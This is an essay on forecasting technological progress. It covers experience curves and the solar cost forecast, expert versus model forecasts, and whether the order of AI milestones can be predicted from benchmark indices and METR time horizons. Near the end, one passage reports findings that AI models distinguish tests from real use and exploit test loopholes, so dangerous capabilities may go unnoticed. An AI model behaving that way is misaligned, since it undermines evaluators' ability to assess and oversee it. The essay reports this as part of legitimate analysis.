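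Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress*, estimate that solar module prices fell by about 11 percent a year while cumulative production doubled every 2.2 years, so each doubling went with a 23 percent fall in price. Moore's law extrapolates the yearly fall and Wright's law extrapolates the fall per doubling, so they give the same forecast as long as production keeps doubling every 2.2 years. If the doubling time rose to 4.4 years, Moore's law would still predict a fall of 11 percent a year, but Wright's law would predict only about 6 percent.

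Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law, Moore's law and four alternatives in hindcasts on 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data each. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's was close behind. A rule that used only annual production, to capture economies of scale, did worse at short range. A rule that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. When records are short, an extra variable mostly helps a formula fit random variation.

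Nagy and colleagues found that forecasting errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws used to predict them. They also found nothing special about the form of progress in computing. Computer memory and beer both followed roughly exponential trends, though memory's was far steeper.

In hindcasts on 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues then gave Wright's law the true figures for later production, which no real forecaster has, and it still did only slightly better than Moore's law. The two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, because cumulative production is a running total and an unusually good or bad year barely changes its growth. Only a long interruption in production would clearly distinguish the laws, and Nagy and colleagues had few examples of one.

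### Whether production causes the fall in cost

This matters for policy because subsidizing production would make a technology cheaper later if production lowers costs, but not if costs simply fall with time. The correlation behind Wright's law could also arise because cheaper products sell better, or because research lowers costs while sales happen to be growing.

The correlation between cumulative production and cost can be misleading, as it is for milk. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the cost measure for American milk fell by about 2 percent a year while cumulative production grew by only 0.7 percent. Taken literally, Wright's law implies that doubling cumulative production would cut the cost of milk by 83 percent. At that growth rate the doubling would take a century, and it is far more plausible that dairy farming improved for other reasons. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Christopher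 Magee and others, who found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

Forecasters who assume that production lowers costs still have to decide which production to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines this problem for electrolyzers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen. It finds that different defensible assumptions about what manufacturers learn from one another lead to materially different forecasts, even with the same learning rate.

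Suppose companies have built one gigawatt of a new electrolyzer and seven gigawatts of older types, and then build eight more gigawatts of the new one. If experience with all types counts, the total has doubled once, from 8 to 16 gigawatts. If only experience with the new type counts, the total has grown from 1 to 9 gigawatts, which is more than three doublings. If cost falls 20 percent with each doubling, the new electrolyzer's cost drops by 20 percent under the first assumption and by about half under the second.

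### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond used the simpler rule, Moore's law, and concentrated on measuring how wrong it would be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then modeled the logarithm of each technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the log cost changes by its average amount μ plus a random shock n, whose typical size is K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage raises the price this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price.

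Nagy and colleagues had instead fitted a straight line through all past log costs, which assumes that prices return to the line after a shock. When they made their forecast, solar prices had recently risen above their long-run trend, so the fitted line implied a sudden drop the next year.

For each hindcast, Farmer and Lafond took six consecutive yearly costs, which give five yearly changes. They used the average change as their estimate of μ and projected it forward from the latest cost for up to 20 years. Then they compared the forecasts with the actual costs, moved the window forward one year and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 forecasts. Because the forecasts overlap heavily, they provide much less independent evidence than 6,391 separate forecasts would. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by running the same procedure on simulated data.

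If the random-walk model is right, the average squared error should grow as follows:

average of (error / K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The number of years ahead is τ, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend.

- The τ term comes from future shocks. They accumulate even if the forecaster knows the true trend exactly.
- The τ²/m term comes from getting the trend slightly wrong. A mistake in the yearly rate repeats every year, so the resulting error grows in proportion to τ and its square in proportion to τ². More data make the mistake smaller.
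- The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) allows for the fact that K is also an estimate. It equals 2 for five yearly changes and is close to 1 for thirty.

In the formula, the two sources of error are equal when τ equals m, that is, when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that point, most of the error comes from misjudging the trend. For a forecast ten years ahead, the term in brackets is 10 + 20 = 30 with five yearly changes of data and 10 + 3 = 13 with 33. An infinitely long record would only reduce it to 10.

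Errors grew with the forecast horizon τ roughly as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to persistent shocks, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They changed the model so that 63 percent of each year's shock carries over into the next, and the predicted errors then matched the actual ones well at almost every forecast horizon.

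However, they chose the figure of 63 percent to fit these same hindcasts, and averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave only about 25 percent. The match is therefore weaker evidence than a test on new data would be. Still, one adjustment worked at nearly every range from one year to twenty, which is fairly impressive.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more past data, from 4 yearly changes up to 16, which suggests that rates of progress are stable enough for old data to help. But when they forecast more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. Few of the technologies have records long enough to test forecasts that far ahead.

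Faster-improving technologies were also more volatile. On average, their volatility, K, was about 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. A typical shock changed the cost of milk by about 2 percent, while a typical shock to the cost of DNA sequencing could more than double it or cut it by more than half. The cost of a fast-improving technology is therefore much harder to predict, but the date when it will reach a given cost is not necessarily harder to predict. The cost of milk fell by about 2 percent a year and that of DNA sequencing by more than half, so in both cases a typical shock equaled about one year of progress.

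### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, using 33 yearly price changes up to 2013. They estimated that prices fell about 10 percent a year (μ = −0.10), with a volatility of K = 0.15. The table applies their formula, including the persistent shocks, to the 2013 price of 82 cents a watt. All prices are in 2013 dollars.

| Year | Median forecast | 95% range | Chance of a higher price than in 2013 |
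|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 | 14% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 | 8% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 | 5% |

The 5 percent chance of a higher price in 2030 is Farmer and Lafond's own figure. Without the persistent shocks, it would be about 1 percent. The forecast range widens each year, but the chance of a higher price falls because the expected decline grows faster than the uncertainty around it.

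By 2030 the highest price in the range is about sixty times the lowest, so we can predict the direction of the price with confidence but not its level. The date when the price will reach a given level is no easier to predict. A typical error ten years ahead equals about seven years of average progress, so a price that the trend reaches in 2023 could easily arrive several years earlier or later. The same calculation gives the probability that one technology becomes cheaper than another, which can be high even when the dates at which each reaches a given price are this uncertain.

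The median forecast now appears to have been too cautious. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that solar costs had fallen by 80 percent within ten years, compared with 63 percent in the median forecast. Under the model, a ten-year fall of at least 80 percent has about a one-in-five chance, so this outcome would be moderately lucky but would not mean the method had failed. The comparison is rough because Gambhir was discussing the price rises of 2021 and his ten years probably began before 2013. But *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) also reports that many published projections for solar and batteries were still too pessimistic.

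The decline in solar prices was also uneven. Quartz reports that prices rose in early 2021 because polysilicon, the raw material for most solar cells, had become much more expensive. Such a rise is an ordinary shock in Farmer and Lafond's model, and one year of rising prices is weak evidence that a long trend has ended.

### Experts against models

Most organizations that need a technology forecast ask experts. Experts know about laboratory results, planned factories and coming shortages, none of which appear in a series of past costs. Does that knowledge improve their forecasts?

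Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert and model-based forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The experts had made their forecasts in various past years, and the researchers generated others for the same years with Moore's or Wright's law. The models' ranges contained the actual cost more often than the experts' did, and their median forecasts were closer to it.

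Experts also tend to be overconfident. Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 costs than the models did. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that earlier reviews found actual values fell outside experts' ranges too often.

Experts' errors go in both directions, which makes them hard to correct. Their forecasts of solar costs were too high, but Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Gambhir suggested to Quartz that social pressure plays a part, because an expert who predicts that costs will fall 80 percent in ten years risks ridicule.

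The models did better than the experts, but Meng and colleagues found that every method underestimated progress for almost every technology. They think the likely cause was that governments adopted policies to support clean energy and markets responded. A model that extrapolates from past data cannot predict such a change. The same policies affect many energy technologies, so the forecast errors for these technologies are likely to go in the same direction. Six technologies that all improved faster than forecast are therefore weaker evidence against the models than six independent errors would be.

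Models also need data, which a new technology lacks. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* notes that experts are often the only source for emerging technologies.

One way around the problem is to ask experts about a technology's characteristics, which they can judge better than its future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customizing. Researchers then look up how fast costs fell for earlier technologies with similar ratings. When they checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent.

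Forecasts of this kind can change the conclusions of a larger analysis. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) used probabilistic cost forecasts for solar, wind, batteries and electrolyzers to compare three paths for the world's energy system. Way and colleagues expected a fast move to clean energy to save trillions of dollars compared with continued use of fossil fuels. Earlier models had often assumed higher costs and slower growth for renewables. The result depends on Wright's law being at least partly causal. If costs would have fallen on the same schedule regardless of how much was built, building early means paying more for equipment that would soon have been cheaper.

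### What cost records leave out

Farmer and Lafond's results apply to technologies that were already improving. They excluded 13 others, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, gasoline, gas pipelines, corn and cane sugar. They decided which to exclude by looking at each technology's whole history, so a forecaster in 1965 would not have known to exclude nuclear power. The estimated 5 percent chance of higher solar prices therefore holds only if solar continues to behave like the technologies they kept.

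The sample is also narrow. About three quarters of the 53 are chemicals, plastics and metals, and many of their records come from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Lafond and colleagues warn that such data are strongly biased, because researchers tend to publish cost curves for products whose costs fell. Gambhir (2021) adds that shortages of materials or physical limits on efficiency could stop a decline that has lasted for decades.

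A more basic limitation is that cost is only one part of a capability. Cost records begin when a product goes on sale, so they cannot be used to predict when the product will be invented. In 1935, for instance, there was no penicillin price trend from which to predict when chemists would purify the drug. Cost per unit also leaves out changes in what the unit does. Television sets improved enormously over the decades, and Farmer and Lafond could not adjust for this. The price of a solar module also excludes the battery that an owner needs for power at night.

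### Steps behind a smooth trend

Performance often improves less evenly than cost. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied 1.74 million electronic components from the catalogs of the distributors DigiKey and Mouser. They hand-picked 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and tracked the frontier of each, defined as the threshold for the top 1 percent of products in the best year so far. They counted a rise of more than about 26 percent from one observation to the next as a substantial advance.

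The study found 63 episodes of substantial advance, 49 of which (77.8 percent) lasted a single year. In the three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3 percent of the total gain, measured in logarithms. Most products were far behind the frontier, and in the typical capability only about 1.5 percent of them reached three quarters of it.

These figures show that large gains were brief, but they do not show that progress follows a special stop-and-start process. If every year had an independent one-in-ten chance of a large advance, about 90 percent of episodes would last one year by luck alone. The frontier is also defined so that it can rise but never fall, which creates steps. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they have not compared their results with a model of smooth progress or of rare random events.

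A steady long-run trend is compatible with steps like these. Suppose a component's best performance doubles with each jump, and jumps have a constant chance of happening, averaging one every five years. Most years would bring no progress, and there is more than a one-in-three chance of none in five years. Someone who measured the trend during such a five-year period would conclude that it had ended. Over a century, however, there would be about 20 jumps, give or take four or five, and performance plotted on a logarithmic scale would be close to a straight line.

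Progress is even smoother when a technology combines many components. If a machine's progress is the average of 25 components that improve in independent jumps, it varies only a fifth as much as the progress of a single component. The average price of a product is even steadier, because it includes the ordinary models that people keep buying after better ones appear. Ge and colleagues' staggered S-curves add up to a smooth total in a similar way.

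Farmer and Lafond's model also describes random jumps reasonably well over long periods, because the sum of the jumps behaves like a random walk with drift. It is least suited to predicting when the next jump will come. In the example, a milestone that needs one more jump is five years away on average, with a 10 percent chance of arriving within about six months and a 10 percent chance of taking more than eleven years. A milestone that needs ten jumps is 50 years away, give or take 16, so the uncertainty is larger in years but much smaller in proportion to the wait.

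M'Hamdi and Jeong widened the sample to 204 capabilities and tried to predict directly whether each would make a substantial advance in a given year. One model used only the frontier's history. Another added twenty indicators from the product catalogs, such as the number of competing manufacturers and how quickly ordinary products were improving.

The extra information made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years and raised the Brier score from 0.098 to 0.105. When the larger model gave an advance a 30 to 40 percent chance, one occurred only 10 percent of the time. The simpler model was not much use either. Advances occurred in 262 of the 2,393 cases, and anyone who knew that rate and gave every case the same 11 percent chance would have scored 0.0975.

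The catalogs contained no prices or sales figures, which might have shown where customers wanted better performance and were willing to pay for it. M'Hamdi and Jeong propose using language models to extract such information from dated company and procurement documents, but they have not yet tested whether doing so would improve the forecasts.

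## Can the order be predicted when the dates cannot?

Even if nobody can say when a technology will make its next big advance, it may be clear which of two milestones will come first. There are three main grounds for such a forecast. One milestone may be part of the other, the same driver may set the pace of both, or someone may have measured both trends and worked out where they cross.

### A part comes before the whole

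Some predictions about order require no data on dates. If a machine can't work without a certain component, the component has to arrive first. A truck that can drive itself in all weather can also drive itself on a dry day, so dry-weather driving can't arrive later than all-weather driving.

A technology that needs several inventions cannot arrive until the last of them does. Suppose a robot needs three inventions, each with a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2035. If the three are independent, the chance of having them all by then is 12.5 percent. If one driver makes all three arrive together, the chance is 50 percent.

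The reasoning fails if the component turns out to be unnecessary. During the Second World War, chemists in Britain and the United States tried to synthesize penicillin, and a forecaster might have assumed that it would become cheap only after they succeeded. Deep-tank fermentation had brought the price of 100,000 units below ten cents by 1949, but the chemist John Sheehan did not achieve a practical synthesis until 1957.

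Forecasts of order are often certain but uninformative when one milestone includes the other. An AI system can't reach an 80 percent success rate on hour-long tasks before it reaches 50 percent, but knowing this doesn't help anyone plan. Forecasts are more useful when they compare milestones that don't include one another.

### When the same driver sets both dates

Suppose the wait for a milestone, T, is the progress it still needs, d, divided by the pace of progress, v. If milestones A and B depend on the same pace, then:

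T_A / T_B = (d_A / v) / (d_B / v) = d_A / d_B

The pace cancels. A forecaster who badly misjudges it will get both dates wrong but still get the order right.

In practice each milestone also has delays and lucky breaks of its own. Suppose the median forecast is 10 years for A and 13 years for B, and the natural logarithm of each wait has a standard deviation of 0.5. These are very uncertain dates. The 80 percent range is about 5 to 19 years for A and 7 to 25 years for B. The chance that A comes first is:

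P(A first) = Φ( ln(13/10) / (0.5 × √(2(1 − ρ))) )

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under the normal curve, and ρ is the correlation between the two errors. The table gives the results of this invented example.

| Correlation between the errors | Chance that A comes first |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 62% |
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 88% |
| 0.99 | More than 99% |

The uncertainty about each date is the same in every row. At a correlation of 0.9, the shared driver accounts for 90 percent of the variance in each wait, and the order depends only on the remaining 10 percent. A negative correlation can arise if two projects compete for the same engineers, so that faster progress on one slows the other.

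The energy forecasts that Meng and colleagues examined had this kind of shared error, probably because the same government policies helped nearly every technology. A shared error can make every predicted date wrong but affect a ranking of the technologies by cost much less.

However, a shared driver only cancels out if both milestones depend on it to the same degree. Suppose milestone A needs ten years of laboratory progress, while milestone B needs five and then eight years of factory construction. At the expected pace, A arrives after 10 years and B after 13. If laboratory progress is twice as fast, they arrive after 5 and 10.5 years. But if it is half as fast, A takes 20 years and B takes 18, because the factories still take eight years to build. The order is least secure when one milestone depends mainly on research and the other on construction, regulation or training people.

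### When two trends cross

If two technologies have long cost records, a forecaster can calculate the chance that one becomes cheaper than the other. Farmer and Lafond did this for solar modules and an imaginary rival that costs a third as much in 2013. The rival's price, like coal's historically, has no upward or downward trend.

Solar prices fall by 0.10 a year in natural logarithms, and the initial gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. The expected crossing therefore comes after 11 years, in 2024. In the random-walk model, the chance that solar is cheaper after τ years is:

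P(solar cheaper) = Φ( (0.10τ − ln 3) / σ )

σ² = (K_S² + K_C²) × A

K_S and K_C are the volatilities of the solar price and the rival's price. The quantity A measures how much forecast errors have built up, including the effect of persistent shocks, and is about 47 after 17 years. Farmer and Lafond plotted this probability for three levels of volatility in the rival's price. The percentages below follow from their formula and solar figures but do not appear in their paper.

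| Years after 2013 | Rival's price does not fluctuate | Rival's price is as volatile as solar's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 18% |
| 11 | 50% | 50% |
| 17 | 72% | 66% |
| 25 | 85% | 77% |

Volatility in the rival's price does not change the expected crossing date, but it moves the probability that solar is cheaper at any other date toward 50 percent. The crossing date is so uncertain that, even if the rival's price never fluctuates, this probability does not reach 90 percent until about 32 years after the start, almost three times the expected wait.

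Farmer and Lafond also assumed that the two prices fluctuate independently. Real competitors often share shocks, such as a rise in interest rates, and these partly cancel in the comparison. If the two prices were equally volatile and their shocks had a correlation of 0.5, the 17-year figure would rise from 66 percent back to 72 percent.

The forecast depends most on the assumption that the rival will not improve. Farmer and Lafond had good reasons to assume this for fossil fuels. They and other collaborators had looked at oil, coal, gas and more than a hundred minerals, and found that all their prices had changed by less than a factor of ten over a century. Coal made up about 40 percent of the cost of coal-fired electricity, so cheaper power plants could reduce only the rest. Even if plants burned coal twice as efficiently, the gain would match only about seven and a half years of average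 progress in solar modules.

The calculation covers only modules, though. Installation and storage costs follow their own trends, so solar modules can become cheap enough to beat a rival years before solar electricity does.

### One capability score for many benchmarks

Most AI milestones have no price, so a forecaster needs another common scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built one from the results of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with the numbers rescaled.

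They assumed that an AI model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. If the two are equal, the model scores 50 percent. The slope α depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large and scores rise quickly once models become good enough. If the benchmark mixes easy tasks with very hard ones, α is small and scores rise slowly.

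Ho and colleagues estimated all of these numbers together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The procedure did not use the models' release dates, yet its estimates of the best models' capability rose roughly in a straight line over time.

In this framework, performance on every benchmark depends on a shared capability. If that capability rises twice as fast, the best models reach every benchmark's pass mark in half the time and in the same order. A forecaster who trusts the framework can therefore predict the order in which models will pass the benchmarks without knowing whether the ECI will rise by 15 or 28 points next year.

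The ranking can depend on the pass mark, however. The capability needed for a score of p is:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

On a scale like the ECI's, a made-up benchmark A has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and a made-up benchmark B has a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.3.

| Pass mark | Capability needed for A | Capability needed for B | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150.0 | 155.0 | A |
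| 68% | 157.5 | 157.5 | Neither |
| 80% | 163.9 | 159.6 | B |

Benchmark A contains many easy tasks, so models reach 50 percent on it early, but its hardest tasks delay a score of 80 percent. If capability rises by 15 points a year, models reach 50 percent on A four months before they do on B, but they reach 80 percent on B more than three months before they do on A. Forecasters therefore cannot say which benchmark AI will solve first until they specify the score that counts as solving it.

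The S-curves fit the data fairly well. They explained an average of 71 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the curves predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to have the opposite pattern. The two companies may therefore reach the same pair of milestones in opposite orders.

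A more serious problem for forecasting is that the difficulty of new benchmarks is hard to estimate. When every model scores close to zero, all the data come from the flat bottom of the S-curve, which looks much the same whether the steep part is near or far. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. The ranking is therefore least reliable for benchmarks that no model has come close to solving, which are the ones forecasters most want to rank.

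FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was one of the hardest benchmarks in their study. A sudden high score on such a benchmark could mean that the problems were easier than they looked, that AI had improved unusually fast at mathematics, or both.

### How AI's time horizon varies between kinds of work

If one number described AI capability well, the same trend should appear in very different kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested this by estimating time horizons from published results on nine benchmarks and from data on Tesla's driving software.

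| Kind of work | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | METR used a different method | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful estimate | No meaningful estimate |

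Progress looked exponential or slightly faster wherever METR could measure it, but the levels differed enormously. AI was about two years behind in computer use. That lag is consistent with a fiftyfold gap, which is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling.

This supports a forecast of the order that does not depend on the pace. As long as the two doubling times stay equal, AI will reach any given time horizon in mathematics before it does in computer use. If both doubling times rose to eight months, the delay would grow to almost four years, but the order would stay the same.

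The order can reverse when doubling times differ, as it does for solar and its rival. If one skill's time horizon doubles every four months and another's every 20 months, the first skill would overtake the second in less than three years, even if its horizon started out 100 times shorter. METR warned that its estimates for individual benchmarks were noisy, and it had few examples of skills with short time horizons, so it could not say whether weak skills generally catch up or stay behind.

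### When longer tasks aren't harder

Ranking tasks by the time they take people assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. METR measures how strongly this holds by how much the odds of success fall each time the length of the task doubles. On its own software tasks, the odds typically fall by a factor of about 1.8. At that rate, a model that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete about 14 percent of eight-hour tasks. METR considers a time horizon meaningless if the factor is below about 1.28 for most models. At 1.28, the same model would complete 32 percent of the eight-hour tasks.

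Some kinds of work fall below that limit. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7 percent of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4 percent of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video needs no more steps of reasoning than one about a short video. AI can also fail at tasks that people finish quickly. Epoch AI has pointed out that AI could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read, at a time when the best systems failed more than half of a set of computer tasks that took people a median of about two minutes.

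More recent tests have the same problem. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, compared how hard each task was for people and for AI agents. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3 percent were also hard for the agents. But 44.4 percent of the tasks that people found easy were hard for the agents too, because those tasks required them to see and operate a screen. The paper concludes that trends from software tasks apply only partly to computer use in general.

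*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) covers a much wider range of work. Experienced workers judged AI's answers to thousands of tasks from the labor market. Progress in "crashing waves" would mean that AI suddenly masters tasks of one length after another, while a "rising tide" would mean that it improves at short and long tasks together. The results looked more like a rising tide, because success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. That would make a task's length a poor guide to when AI will master it.

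The same study found that the length of tasks AI could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, even faster than METR's trend. A flat curve of success rate against task length helps explain this. If tasks twice as long are barely harder, a small gain in success rate is enough to double the time horizon. Comparing doubling times between kinds of work can therefore be misleading if their curves have different slopes.

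Even in software, a task's length is sometimes a poor guide to when AI will master it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast that AI will master a particular 4-minute task before a particular 15-minute one is little better than a guess.

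Tasks of similar length can also differ greatly in how difficult they are for a model. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something besides length clearly matters, and a forecaster who could identify it could rank tasks of similar length.

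Differences in pace between domains are harder still to establish. *Think Fast* (2026) measured time horizons for models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The horizons doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the type of task. But adding longer tasks to the overall estimate gave a confidence interval of 155 to 612 days, which is wider than that range, so the data can't show which type of task is improving fastest.

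### Success half the time or almost every time

The order in which AI becomes able to do different tasks can depend on the required success rate, just as the order in which it passes benchmarks can depend on the pass mark. For example, AI might complete month-long tasks half the time before it completes hour-long tasks 99 percent of the time.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an AI agent may face a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. If so, an agent that succeeds half the time on 69-hour tasks would succeed 99 percent of the time on one-hour tasks. Agents would therefore reach 99 percent success on one-hour tasks before they reached 50 percent success on tasks that take a working month of 160 hours.

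*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reviews later analyses, which instead found that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. One analysis put the parameter that determines how quickly it falls between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Over that range, the same calculation requires a time horizon of about 110 to 1,160 hours for 99 percent success on hour-long tasks, so either milestone could come first.

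The falling risk could mean that an agent becomes safer as it gets further into any given task. It could also mean that some tasks are easy for AI and others nearly impossible, so the ones it is still working on after many steps are mostly easy ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that a curve of success against task length can't separate the two explanations, even with more data, and that researchers need repeated runs on the same tasks. GPT-5 is certain to succeed at some tasks and certain to fail at others, which suggests that differences between tasks are at least part of the answer.

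Measuring high reliability directly is also difficult. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99 percent time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1 percent of them. METR's existing 80 percent horizons aren't fully independent of its 50 percent horizons, because it derives both from a single two-parameter curve fitted to each model's results.

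### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A ranking based on present scores would be little use if new abilities appeared without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known case that they do. It calls an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. In arithmetic, for example, models got almost no answers right until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply.

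Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method often creates the jump. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each step right 50 percent of the time, it completes the task 0.1 percent of the time. Its completion rate rises to 11 percent at 80 percent per step, and to 60 percent at 95 percent per step. Its skill at each step improves gradually, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Much of the suddenness disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit or used enough questions to detect very low success rates.

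Scoring partial credit helps with forecasting because it can reveal progress before the final score moves. The jump in the final score still matters, because someone who needs all ten steps done correctly has no use for a system that manages eight, and will experience its improvement as sudden.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. It compares models by how well they predict text. On some tasks, models performed at the level of guessing until their text prediction passed a threshold, even with scores that allow gradual improvement. The threshold was similar for models of different sizes, so how well a model predicts text may be a better basis for forecasts than its size.

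Extra training on a task can also reveal an ability early. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that this training made the jump in performance appear in weaker models. They used this result to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give for hardware and spending, computing power increases roughly fourfold in a year, so the method gives useful warning, but only about a year in advance.

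*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found that newer models had often practiced the types of question that appear in benchmarks. When the researchers gave every model the same practice before testing it, apparent jumps in performance became more gradual. The order in which abilities appear therefore depends partly on what companies choose to train for, and they can change that choice after a forecast is made.

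### When the measurements change

Even a correct theory of the order would be hard to test with existing data. In the preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined public records for 62 AI systems. Only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a time horizon from METR. Companies had kept the computing power secret for most closed models, and METR had not published a time horizon for any of the open models in the sample. Seven systems are far too few to establish whether computing power is a shared driver of different capabilities.

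The records also depend heavily on METR, which was the source of 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's collection. If METR's tasks favor one type of skill, all 52 results share that bias. Costa did not collect every published result, so the exact proportion applies only to his sample.

Some of this bias comes from how researchers choose tasks. METR says it mostly creates tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within one or two years, so skills that will take much longer are likely to be missing. In its comparison of domains, METR noted that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that its benchmarks hardly test.

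Revising a test can change its scale. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both its original tasks and its revised set from January 2026. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, though with only seven models the true figure could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39. At 1.2, a 16-fold rise on the old scale would be a 28-fold rise on the new one, even though the models are the same. METR did not retest its models from before 2023, and says that growth rates from the two versions are not directly comparable over the whole period.

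An order forecast is especially vulnerable to such changes if they affect only one of the two trends. If researchers measure coding on a new scale and computer use on an old one, one trend can appear to pull away from the other when it hasn't. A change that affects both trends in the same way does less harm. METR similarly notes that, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, the difference between two models' time horizons is somewhat more certain than either time horizon alone, but it still considers a difference of 10 or 20 percent meaningless.

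The scoring method can matter as much as the tasks. METR found that AI agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks whether it passes a set of tests. Writing code that passes the tests and writing code that a customer would accept are therefore different milestones, and AI may reach them years apart.

Models have also become harder to test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Exploiting a loophole can make a capability seem to arrive earlier than it does. If a model behaves differently in tests, a dangerous capability may go unnoticed until after the model is in use. Protective tools rarely go unnoticed, because their developers want to show that they work. Test results may therefore make protection seem to arrive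 earlier, relative to the danger, than it does.

### When an order forecast deserves trust

If two milestones are far enough apart, their order can be predictable even when their dates are very uncertain. In the example with medians of 10 and 13 years, the order was fairly predictable only because the milestones shared a driver. If the errors were the same size but independent, the second median would have to be about 25 years for the first milestone to have a 90 percent chance of arriving first. With a correlation of 0.9, a little over 13 years would be enough.

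The forecaster therefore needs evidence that the errors are shared. The best evidence is that past forecasts for the two technologies were too early or too late at the same times. Without such a record, it is safer to assume that the errors are independent and to trust only large gaps between the predicted dates. The two milestones must also be defined at the same stage, such as demonstration or wide use, and require the same success rate.

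The forecast that AI will reach a given time horizon in mathematics before it does in computer use is fairly well supported. In 2025 the time horizon in mathematics was at least forty times as long, the doubling times were similar, and the same general-purpose models do both kinds of work. Support is much weaker for a ranking of two unsolved benchmarks whose estimated difficulties differ by five ECI points. At 15 points a year, the gap is only four months, and a different pass mark or one company's decision to train for the second benchmark could reverse the order.

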